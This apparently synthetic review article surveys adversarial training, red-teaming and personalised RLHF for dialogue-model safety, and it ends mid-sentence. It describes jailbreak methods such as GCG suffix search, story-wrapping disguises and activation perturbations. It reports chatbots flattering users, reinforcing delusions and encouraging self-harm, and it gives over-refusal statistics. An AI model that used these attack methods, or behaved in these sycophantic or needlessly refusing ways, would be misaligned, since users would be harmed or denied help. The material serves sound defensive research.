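# Adversarial training and personalised reinforcement learning for reducing harm in dialogue models

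## Harm in conversation and how dialogue models are trained

A dialogue model is a language model that its developers have trained to hold a conversation, such as a chatbot, an assistant or a companion app. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, then use shorter training runs to teach it to answer people usefully and avoid doing harm. Adversarial training and personalised reinforcement learning are two families of methods for these later runs. In adversarial training, developers train the model on inputs that people or algorithms have picked to make it fail. Personalised reinforcement learning uses a reward that depends on who is talking to the model. Both usually modify a standard method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but they change different parts of it, and which part matters depends on the type of harm developers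 want to reduce.

### Kinds of harm

A dialogue model can help someone who means to hurt other people, for example by giving a user usable instructions for building a bomb. One reply can provide this help, but a user may also spread the request over several innocent-looking messages.

The model can also harm the person it is talking to. Bad advice can do this in a single reply, for example when a user describes chest pain and the model recommends rest. Reinforced delusion and dependence take longer to develop and may not be traceable to any one reply. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes harm from a single wrongful output, harm from prolonged exposure over many turns, and a slower long-term harm that shifts a person's expectations and emotional judgement without the person noticing. Content moderation examines outputs one by one, so it can miss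 the slower harms.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how harm can build up slowly in conversation. It examines chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly from chats with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with a smaller share from GPT-5. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages, and conversations continued for more than twice as long after romantic messages as after others. Flattery that is harmless in most conversations probably does harm when it is repeated thousands of times to someone who believes he has worked out faster-than-light travel.

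Some single replies in these logs also went badly wrong. Users expressed suicidal or self-harming thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of those cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. The logs come from people who volunteered because something had gone wrong, and there was no comparison group. A language model did most of the labelling, and its labels agreed only moderately with those of human readers. The logs are therefore useful for describing what such a spiral looks like, but not for estimating how common it is or how far the chatbot caused it.

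Some evidence on dependence comes from following people over time. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), participants who talked repeatedly with a sycophantic AI (one that agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests) reported lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions over the course of the study.

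Dialogue models can also produce offensive or unfair speech. Anyone can recognise a slur in a single reply, but unfairness is harder to see. Suppose a model tends to read the same complaint as anger when a man writes it and as distress when a woman does. Each reading may look reasonable on its own, and the pattern shows only when someone compares replies across many users. This harm builds up across people, whereas delusion and dependence build up over time. Ifländer and colleagues count this kind of misreading as a harm to the whole group, and say it also leads people to censor what they express.

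### RLHF, step by step

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe a three-stage pipeline. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to a set of messages and developers train the model to imitate those answers. This gives the model a conversational manner, but good answers are expensive to write, and for a quality like politeness or harmlessness there is seldom a single correct answer to imitate. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better.

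The second stage therefore collects preference pairs, each consisting of two replies to the same message and a record of which one a person preferred. The survey's running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on replies from many models. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma. Another says it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and suggests checking a recent source. The user prefers the second reply.

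From many such pairs developers train a reward model, which takes a message and a reply and outputs one number. In practice it is often a language model with its final layer swapped for one that produces a score. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write $x$ for the message (or the whole conversation so far), $y_w$ for the preferred reply, $y_l$ for the other one and $r$ for the reward. Then

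$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}$$

If the two rewards are equal, each reply has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward reply a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training fits the reward function to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Adding 5 to every reward changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the gaps. A reward of 3 therefore means only that the reply is more likely to be chosen than one with a lower reward, not that it is good or safe.

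In the third stage reinforcement learning adjusts the model itself. Seen as a rule that gives each possible reply a probability, the model is called a policy, written $\pi$. The policy produces replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (often one called PPO, proximal policy optimisation) makes high-scoring replies more probable. The objective is expected reward minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

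Here $\rho$ is the distribution from which training messages come, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the policy before this stage, usually the output of supervised fine-tuning. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) term measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. It is the average, over replies produced by the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of their new to old probabilities, and it is zero if the policy has not changed. The number $\tau$ sets how large the penalty is for a given amount of movement. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards replies that score well only because of errors in the reward model.

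This objective has an exact solution, which Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, write out. In the notation above,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\tau\big)$$

The solution shows the limits of what RLHF can achieve even when everything goes right. With $\tau = 1$, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the better reply over the worse by about 2.7. With $\tau = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. The factor is always finite, so if the starting model could produce a harmful reply, the trained one still can, only more rarely. An attacker tries to find the messages for which harmful replies are not rare.

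Most RLHF methods also make a simplification that matters for the slow harms. Liu, Shi and Sun explain that these methods treat each message as an independent problem. The reward for a reply doesn't account for where the conversation goes next. Similarly, the people who supply the preferences can score only a single response and don't see the effects of months of talk, as Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* points out in its summary of the affective-safety work.

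### Attack success rate and over-refusal

Researchers mostly measure the safety of a dialogue model with two rates. The first, the attack success rate, is the share of harmful attempts that get a harmful reply. To measure it, researchers collect harmful requests and send them to the model, either disguised or unchanged. A judge then marks each reply as a success or a failure for the attacker. The judge can be a person, another model, or sometimes a crude search for certain phrases.

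The rate therefore depends on choices unrelated to the model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons fail this way because the two rates describe different sets of requests, use different definitions of success, or rest on judges that make mistakes. The number of tries also matters a great deal. If a request draws a harmful reply 1% of the time, someone who samples one reply will report a rate of 1%, while someone who samples fifty and counts the request as a success if any of them is harmful will report close to 40%, assuming the tries are independent.

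Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. It mostly affects requests that resemble harmful ones. For example, a request for a program that reads public government files is only a few words away from a request for a program that deletes them. The over-refusal rate and the attack success rate only make sense together, since a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a training method that cut the over-refusal rate from 45.3% to 9.9% on OR-Bench, a test built from harmless requests that look suspicious.

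Both rates suit the first kind of harm, where a single reply to a request is either dangerous or not. They are of little use for detecting harm to a user who is slowly losing touch with reality. A chatbot could refuse every request for weapon instructions and answer every harmless question, yet spend three months agreeing with a user who believes they are a prophet.

### Two assumptions in the standard recipe

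Two symbols in the RLHF objective carry assumptions about people. One is $\rho$, the distribution of messages used in training. Training maximises an average over this distribution, so messages that almost never occur in it contribute almost nothing, and the policy's behaviour on them depends on how it generalises from the other messages. RLHF works to the extent that the messages people send in use resemble those in training. Ordinary users' messages are often similar enough, but attackers deliberately look for messages that training left out.

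Adversarial training drops this assumption. It includes attacks in the training distribution, and in some versions keeps changing them as the model improves. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) contrast RLHF, which optimises a model against static, human-curated data, with their method, Self-RedTeam, in which the model faces attacks generated during training.

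The reward $r(x,y)$ depends on the message $x$ and the reply $y$, but not on the user. Li and colleagues call this assumption preference uniformity. Under it, the probability of preferring reply $y_1$ to reply $y_2$ is the same for every user $u$, so $P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x,u) = P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$. When people disagree, fitting one reward to their pooled choices amounts to a majority vote. Personalised reinforcement learning drops the assumption by letting the reward depend on the user as well, $r(x,y,u)$.

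Personalisation has an obvious appeal for tone or length, but the case for it is less obvious for harm. Li and colleagues allow that uniformity may be reasonable for preferences that people share, such as safety and factuality. They are surely right about the bomb, because working instructions are a bad reply whoever asks. It is much less clear that uniformity is reasonable for harm to the user. A strict fasting plan is ordinary advice for most adults but dangerous for someone recovering from an eating disorder.

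Even with $u$ added, scoring each reply with a single number assumes that a person has stable, consistent preferences. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* traces the justification for this to von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem that preferences obeying certain axioms can be represented by one utility function. The lecture then points out that the preferences RLHF collects break nearly all of those axioms. These preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and can be circular.

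### Jaques's argument: the user as a fixed environment

In *LLM Safety is a Multi-agent Problem*, an invited talk at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Natasha Jaques argues that the two assumptions are a single mistake. She lists the ways that language models can still fail their users (telling them how to make a bioweapon, saying something inappropriate, trying to manipulate them) and attributes them all to safety training that treats the user as a static environment, when users are "dynamic, non-stationary, best-responding agents". "Best-responding", a term from game theory, means that each user does what serves them best given how the model behaves, and adapts when the model changes.

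In an earlier talk, *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* (2025), Jaques described how models are usually trained to resist attacks. One team attacks a fixed model, then gives the successful attacks to another team, which trains the model on them. The search keeps finding the same few exploits because nothing forces it to look for others, and the model remains vulnerable to new attacks from users. She proposes training the attacker and defender together, so that whenever the defender fixes a weakness, the attacker has to look for a new one.

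The link to personalisation is less direct, and the ICLR abstract does not use the word. It describes a study of how language models distort people's writing, attributes the distortion to RLHF that fails to consider the user as a dynamic agent, and suggests that methods "capable of adapting online to the user" may help. Jaques's invited talk at the NeurIPS conference, *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, makes the link explicit with a reward that encourages the model to learn about its user during a conversation.

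The writing study appears to be *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), which Jaques co-authored. In it, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to a language model. Essays that stayed neutral on the question were nearly 70% more common among people who used the model heavily. Three commercial models also revised 86 student essays from 2021, and they changed the meaning even when asked only to fix the grammar. Both experiments compare people's own writing with writing that a model produced or edited. To show that RLHF is responsible, one would want to compare the same model before and after RLHF, so for now that explanation is Jaques's hypothesis.

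*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) makes the general argument that standard reinforcement learning assumes an environment whose responses follow fixed rules, whatever policy the learner adopts. Once a system is in use, people, institutions and other algorithms adapt to it, so the rules start to depend on the policy. For example, students study differently when they have an AI tutor, so their behaviour no longer matches what the tutor was built for. What people want also shifts, and the paper offers clinical reports of AI-associated delusions as an extreme case. The paper argues that modelling how people will adapt, and training on that, would not solve the problem, because wide deployment creates situations with no precedent in the data and people who expect to be predicted will react to the prediction. It is a position paper,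 and its best-documented cases are pricing algorithms and recommender systems, which are quite different from a chatbot talking to one person.

The framing fits attackers well, since an attacker who reads a refusal and rewrites the request is best-responding in the game-theoretic sense. It fits personalisation less well. A reward $r(x,y,u)$ that developers fit once to each person's past choices accounts for differences between users but not for how users react to the model, so each user is still modelled as a fixed environment. If a conversation is changing someone's beliefs and wants, a more accurate record of their past preferences won't reveal the change, and using an accurate record of their current preferences might make things worse.

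## Training on attacks: people, search algorithms and changed activations

Where RLHF optimises an average over its training messages, adversarial training aims at the reply to the worst message an attacker can find. Write $b$ for a behaviour developers want to prevent, such as insulting the user, $\mathcal{A}(b)$ for the inputs an attacker could use to bring it about, $\theta$ for the model's weights, and $\mathcal{L}_\theta(x,b)$ for a loss that is high when input $x$ makes the model behave that way. The objective is

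$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{b}\Big[\max_{x\in\mathcal{A}(b)}\mathcal{L}_\theta(x,b)\Big]$$

The inner step (the max) searches for the input with the highest loss. The outer step (the min) changes the weights to lower the loss on that input. A different input then usually has the highest loss, so training alternates between the two steps.

A model's worst-case rate of harmful replies can be much higher than its average rate. Suppose a request has a thousand possible wordings, and the model gives a harmful reply 1% of the time to 999 of them and 90% of the time to the other one. The average rate is about 1.1%, but an attacker who finds that one wording succeeds 90% of the time.

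Red teaming is the inner step of adversarial training on its own. People or programs look for failures and report them without changing the model. Red teaming becomes adversarial training only when developers train the model on those failures.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a dialogue model, because there are too many possible messages. Every method uses a limited search instead, and the trained model can be expected to resist only the kinds of attack that the search finds. Developers have used human attackers, algorithms that optimise text, and direct changes to the model's activations. They can also train a second model as the attacker, which the next section covers.

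### Attacks written by people

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, borrowed a loop that programmers had used for writing secure software. They applied it to a classifier that labels messages as safe or offensive, not to a chatbot. They first trained the classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers then tried to break it by writing messages that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. To fix it, the researchers retrained it on those messages and all the earlier data. They ran three rounds of breaking and fixing, with 1,000 messages in each.

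Workers had five chances per session to score a point, with two tries at each. They averaged 4.56 points against the original classifier, 2.56 against the second and 1.6 against the third. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the newest one. This extra condition explains almost none of the drop in scores, because under 1% of messages fooled the newest classifier but not the original.

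More data of any kind might have produced the same improvement, so Dinan and colleagues also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who were not trying to fool a classifier. The table gives F1 scores in per cent. F1 combines the share of flagged messages that are offensive with the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags.

| Training data | Round 1 attacks | Round 2 attacks | Round 3 attacks | Wikipedia comments |
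|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 83.3 |
| With 3,000 ordinary offensive messages | 68.6 | 31.8 | 13.7 | 82.1 |
| With 3,000 adversarial messages | 78.2 | 62.1 | 59.9 | 78.0 |

The original classifier's scores are zero because every attack in the collection had already fooled it. Training on the ordinary messages helped a lot against the first attacks but very little against the third round. By then, workers had moved on to insults that a list of bad words would miss. In a sample of first-round attacks, none contained profanity, compared with 13% of the ordinary offensive messages, and 23% used negation, compared with 12%. Training on the adversarial data lowered the score on the Wikipedia comments by about five points.

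The 59.9 comes from held-out messages from the same round that supplied some of the training data, so it doesn't measure resistance to new attacks. In a better test, workers attacked the final classifier by adding a reply to an existing conversation, and their average score went back up to 2.89. A classifier that reads one message at a time can't detect that "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmful as a reply to "Should I hurt myself?" Retraining on these attacks with the conversation included gave an F1 of 66.4, compared with 59.0 without it.

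A year later, in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) had people attack chatbots directly. In their Bot-Adversarial Dialogue task, workers held 14-turn conversations with a bot, tried to provoke it into saying something offensive, and marked each of its replies as safe or unsafe. They collected 5,784 conversations. Workers were better at provoking offensive replies later in a conversation, which Xu and colleagues attributed to workers learning the particular bot's weak points.

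One way to make a chatbot safer is to add a separate classifier that checks both the user's message and the bot's draft reply, and changes the subject if either looks unsafe. Another is to train the generator itself to respond safely. Xu and colleagues did this by running a classifier over the training conversations and, wherever it flagged a message or a reply, replacing the reply with a change of subject. They called this "baked-in" safety. Deleting the offensive conversations would have been easier, but then the model would have had no examples of how to answer abuse, and these models often copied what users said to them.

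Human raters judged replies to 180 adversarial conversations. Without protection, the chatbot BlenderBot gave a safe reply 55.0% of the time. Baked-in training raised this to 75.6%, and using the same classifier as a filter raised it to 87.2%. A filter trained on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data reached 94.4%, but that figure also benefits from better data, so the fair comparison between training and filtering is 75.6% against 87.2%. In ordinary chat, the best filter changed the subject in only 0.3% of replies, and people didn't find the bot significantly less engaging.

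The filter clearly performed better, but anyone who downloads an open model can remove its filter. Xu and colleagues gave this as one reason to keep working on training safety into the model itself. The test also used a fixed set of conversations that workers had written against various earlier bots, so nobody could adapt their attacks to the filtered system, as a real attacker would.

### Red-team data in RLHF

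Anthropic's early work used attacks to train the reward model. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected two sets of preference pairs. In one, crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In the other, they tried to draw out harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. The initial batch had about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-team comparisons.

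A reward model trained on either set alone did much worse than chance on the other. This makes sense, because the most helpful answer to someone planning a bank robbery is also the most harmful. A reward model trained on both sets could handle both, and it supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, reports that the model trained on both sets was significantly more harmless than one trained on helpfulness data alone.

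Because workers picked the worse reply and that reply became part of the conversation, red-team conversations got steadily worse, and after the first turn the data contained hardly any good answers to a hostile user. The model learned what to avoid but not what to do instead, and a flat refusal was enough to score well. At one stage, many of the trained policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues had hoped for a model that acted more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the person out of it. They partly achieved this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and they advised others to have workers choose the best reply.

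The procedure also falls short of the min-max objective because the outer step, training the model, continued for weeks after the inner step, finding attacks, had stopped. Bai and colleagues updated their models roughly weekly for about five weeks and collected new comparisons from each version, but these 22,000 comparisons were all about helpfulness. Nearly all the red-team data came from a model that had not yet been through RLHF. The training data therefore included no attacks on any new weaknesses the trained models had.

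### Sparrow: one rule at a time

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, which DeepMind built from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. In the attack task, each participant received one rule and tried to get the model to break it. The researchers used these conversations to train a rule reward model, which estimates the probability that Sparrow has broken a given rule. They kept collecting attacks on each improved version of Sparrow and training on them.

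Asking people about one rule at a time worked better than asking them to look for harm in general. People told to look for any harm rarely thought of asking for financial advice, even with all the specific rules listed for them. Raters also agreed more about whether a specific rule had been broken (0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) than about general harm (0.37). And a classifier that took the rule as part of its input learned more from the same few hundred conversations than one trained only to tell "safe" from "unsafe".

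The reinforcement learning stage added the rule reward to an ordinary preference reward. Sparrow was trained on a mixture of factual questions, conversations with people (including attacks), adversarial questions written by a language model, and conversations with itself. Glaese and colleagues also tested versions with parts of this left out. With the preference reward alone, people liked the replies much more, but the model broke rules more often. Adding either attacks or the rule reward reduced rule-breaking, and adding both gave the lowest rate. So a reward that penalises rule-breaking isn't enough if training rarely includes conversations likely to provoke it.

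DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) reports that participants who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations, and that the original model broke the rules roughly three times as often. The best version of Sparrow also drafted eight replies each time and showed the one that the reward models scored highest, so some of the improvement probably comes from this selection rather than from changed weights.

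Sparrow did not improve on five rules: those on stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions and insults. Glaese and colleagues suggest three causes. First, Sparrow could search the web, and often found convincing pages to support a medical answer or a stereotype. Second, many of the people who rated which replies were better had never worked on the rules, and may have rewarded violations without knowing it. Third, to protect participants' well-being, the researchers collected less data on the most unpleasant subjects, which included all five rules. This last cause is harder to fix, because collecting more attacks from people would mean asking them to write and read more of the most distressing material.

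Some measures of fairness also got worse. Glaese and colleagues scored bias from −1 (every answer goes against the stereotype) to 1 (every answer follows it). On Winogender, which tests whether a model assigns pronouns to occupations by gender stereotype, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.10 after reinforcement learning. On BBQ, another test, the average score for questions that don't contain enough information to answer rose from 0.05 to 0.10, with increases in 10 of 11 categories. Much of this seems to come from the trained model saying "I don't know" less often and leaning towards the stereotype when it guessed. The changes are small, but such attack data could hardly have prevented them, since each participant judges one conversation at a time.

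### Attacks found by search algorithms

Using an algorithm to generate attacks spares people from working with unpleasant material. *HarmBench* (2024), which introduced a standard test for attacks and defences, also proposed a training method called R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense). R2D2 generates attacks with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an algorithm that edits the text of a prompt to make a chosen harmful string as probable as possible.

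Search algorithms are slow because text comes in whole tokens (words or pieces of words). An algorithm can't shift a word slightly in the direction that raises the loss, so it has to propose swaps and run the model many times to see which ones work. GCG needs about 20 minutes to find a single attack on a model with 7 billion parameters, using an A100 (a data-centre graphics processor). Finding a new attack for each training example this way takes too long to be practical.

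R2D2 saves time by keeping a pool of 180 attacks and improving them as training proceeds. At each training step it draws eight attacks, improves each with five GCG steps against the current model, and updates the model's weights. Every 50 steps it resets 20% of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The full run took 500 steps and 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Finding eight new attacks from scratch at every step would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours for the search alone.

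The loss has three terms. Write $p(t\mid x)$ for the probability that the model answers attack $x$ with the harmful string $t$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{-\log\big(1-p(t\mid x)\big)}_{\text{away}}\;\underbrace{-\log p(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x)}_{\text{toward}}\;+\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

The "away" term makes the harmful string less likely. It is about 2.3 when the string has a probability of 90% and only 0.01 when the probability is 1%, so it has little effect once the attack has failed. The "toward" term makes a fixed refusal more likely. Without it, the model could avoid the harmful string by producing nonsense. The last term is supervised fine-tuning on harmless conversations, to keep the model useful.

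GCG's success rate was 5.9% against the model trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% against two sizes of Llama 2 Chat, Meta's 2023 model, which was the next most robust to GCG. R2D2 also lowered the success rate of every other attack, but by less for attacks that don't resemble GCG, such as PAIR and TAP, in which a language model rewrites the request in natural prose. Both Llama models were more robust on average across all attacks. *HarmBench* concludes that training may need several different kinds of attack, as one would expect if the inner search covers only part of $\mathcal{A}(b)$.

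*HarmBench* describes general performance as preserved. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability scored out of ten, the trained model got 6.0 and Mistral 7B Instruct got 6.5. Half a point is a noticeable loss, but the two models were trained with different recipes, so training on attacks may not account for all of it. MT-Bench also doesn't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, which is a risk when the training target is a fixed refusal.

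### Attacks on activations

The search takes much less computation if the attack doesn't have to be text. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer produces new lists of numbers, called activations. These numbers can be changed by small amounts, so an algorithm can follow the gradient of the loss directly.

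*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) uses continuous attacks that change the embeddings. Latent adversarial training, which Casper and colleagues introduced and Sheshadri and colleagues developed further, changes the activations at layers inside the model. If $f(x)$ is the activations at the chosen layer and $g$ is the rest of the model, the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the activations, and the model outputs $g(f(x)+\delta)$. A limit on the size of $\delta$ stops the attacker from overwriting the request.

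*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives a version of the objective that follows Casper and colleagues. Each training example has a prompt $x$, a harmless reply $y$ and a harmful reply $\tilde y$:

$$\min_\theta\max_{\|\delta\|_2<6}\;\mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y\big)-\mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

If $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual loss, the negative log of a reply's probability, the difference is $\log\frac{p(\tilde y)}{p(y)}$, the log odds of the harmful reply over the harmless one. The attacker looks for the perturbation that maximises these odds, and training lowers them. The attacker takes 16 gradient steps, each a forward and a backward pass through the model, which should take seconds, compared with 20 minutes for GCG. Training only small add-on matrices instead of all the weights saves more time.

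These log odds have no lower limit, so training can keep improving its score by making a harmful reply a thousand times less likely when it is already one in a million, which may damage other abilities. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses latent training to stop models from leaking private information. To avoid this problem, it uses the same kind of "away" term as R2D2 and leaves out any token whose probability has already fallen below about 0.7%. Its loss has four terms: away, toward, supervised fine-tuning on harmless prompts, and a KL penalty with half the weight of the others. The attack runs for eight steps.

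Both versions are targeted, so someone has to write the harmful reply in advance. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) sets out an untargeted form, in which the attacker only tries to push the model away from the good reply and training pulls it back. This suits failures that developers haven't thought of. It still needs a reply that is good in itself, and for a harm like growing dependence it is hard to say what that would be.

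### Why a perturbation that matches no sentence can help

Most perturbations of a model's activations could not result from any typed message, so training against them looks like a waste of effort if attackers can only send messages.

The case for doing it rests on a simple bound. Take a plainly worded harmful request $x$ and a disguised version $x'$. Suppose that at the chosen layer their activations are within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other. Then $f(x')$ is just $f(x)+\delta$ for some permitted $\delta$, and so

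$$\mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x'))\big)\;\le\;\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta)\big)$$

Training that lowers the right-hand side also lowers the upper bound on the loss for every disguise inside the ball, including ones nobody has written yet. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) similarly describes the perturbations as exposing weaknesses without the need for an example of an input that triggers them.

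Perturbing a middle layer instead of the embeddings should make the ball of allowed perturbations more useful. Two messages that mean the same thing but share no words have very different embeddings, but their activations may be close once the model has processed their meaning. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) makes a similar argument that robustness at this level can be more durable than robustness to particular inputs.

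The bound is weaker in practice than in theory. A few gradient steps find a bad perturbation but not necessarily the worst one, so the true bound may be higher than training suggests. The bound also doesn't cover disguised requests whose activations fall outside the ball, and a long conversation that gradually works up to a request probably produces activations far from those of the request stated plainly. A larger ball would cover more disguises, but also more activations that no sentence can produce. At some size it would include the activations of harmless requests, which the model would then learn to refuse.

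There is no agreed way to choose the size of the perturbation or the layer to perturb. The 2025 refusal paper perturbs the fourth layer of Llama 2 7B, the sparse-autoencoder paper perturbs the embeddings and three later layers, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* perturbs four layers spread from about 20% to 90% of the way through the model. The last two papers limit the size to 6 and 2 respectively, but these limits aren't directly comparable because the typical size of activations differs between models.

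### Where latent training stands in 2026

Researchers now treat latent adversarial training as an established technique that they can build on or compare new defences with. Much of the recent work applies it to problems other than harmful dialogue. *Same Question, Different Words* uses it to make a model answer consistently when users rephrase a question. A defence against reworded attacks needs similar consistency, but it has to work against people who, unlike ordinary users, are deliberately looking for a phrasing that makes the model fail.

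*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* trains a model on statements from a personality questionnaire instead of harmful requests. The perturbation pushes the model to agree with an undesirable statement, and training teaches it to keep disagreeing. If this carries over to conversation, developers could get some protection without collecting attacks, which would ease the problem that Sparrow's researchers had with their participants. That protection would depend heavily on generalisation, since disagreeing with a one-line statement is much easier than resisting a persistent user.

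Researchers are still trying to reduce the computation that latent training needs, even though the inner search takes little. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) proposes a lighter form that avoids updating all the weights. It tests the method on language models used as classifiers and names open-ended generation as the next step. Dinan and colleagues similarly hardened a classifier in 2019 and left the chatbot for later. When Xu and colleagues moved on to the chatbot, training the generator gave a clearly smaller gain than filtering its replies, so results on classifiers may well overstate how much latent training can help a model that has to write the replies itself.

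## Training an attacker model and a defender model against each other

Developers can also train a language model to write the attacks. This attacker model writes readable text, as people do, and is fast enough to supply new attacks throughout the defender's training.

Attacks that developers collect in advance become less useful for training as the defender learns to answer them safely. Reinforcement learning makes replies that score above average more probable and replies that score below average less probable. If a stored attack gets a harmful reply half the time, the defender's replies to it differ in score, and training can favour the safe ones. Once the defender answers that attack safely every time, all its replies score the same and the attack no longer changes the weights. The defender may still have weaknesses that none of the stored attacks expose. Liu and colleagues found that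 a defender trained on fixed prompts soon did almost perfectly on those prompts, but did worse on unfamiliar tests than a defender whose attacker kept changing.

Training only the attacker doesn't work well either. An attacker trained against a fixed defender ended up wrapping the request in a detailed story in 86.3% of its attacks. The defender never learned to resist this tactic, so training didn't push the attacker to try others.

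Their method, Self-RedTeam, therefore trains the attacker and the defender at the same time. A single model plays both roles, with one instruction to attack and another to defend.

### One round of Self-RedTeam

Each round starts with a seed, a plainly worded request from the public dataset WildJailbreak. Liu and colleagues used 26,000 seeds, half of them harmful and half harmless. Half of each kind go to the defender unchanged, and the attacker rewrites the rest. It disguises a harmful seed while keeping its aim, and makes a harmless seed look suspicious while keeping it harmless. Without the harmless seeds, the defender could win every round by refusing everything.

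The attacker and the defender each write private reasoning before a public answer. The attacker's answer is the new prompt, and the defender's is its reply. Neither sees the other's reasoning, and the judge ignores it.

The judge is WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters. It gives three yes-or-no labels: whether the attacker's prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender's game reward has two terms. One is positive if the reply is harmless and negative if it is harmful. The other is positive if the defender refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one, and negative otherwise. If both terms have size 1, the totals are:

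| Attacker's prompt | Defender's reply | Harm term | Refusal term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Safe reply that isn't a refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Safe answer | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The attacker's game reward is the same number with the opposite sign. These totals favour flat refusals. Bai and colleagues had hoped their "hostage negotiator" would try to talk someone out of a robbery, but a reply that does this scores 0 unless the classifier counts it as a refusal. A harmful answer to a harmless question also gets the same total as a needless refusal.

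Both roles also get a small reward for correctly separating their reasoning from their answer, and a small penalty for getting the format wrong. The attacker gets a further reward if its rewritten prompt keeps the seed prompt's label, harmful or harmless, and a penalty if the label changes. This label term keeps a balance of harmful and harmless prompts in training, which makes the defender less likely to refuse harmless requests.

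Because one set of weights learns from two opposite rewards, Self-RedTeam normalises the rewards separately for each role. Let $A_P$ be the reward for role $P$ minus a KL penalty. Training uses

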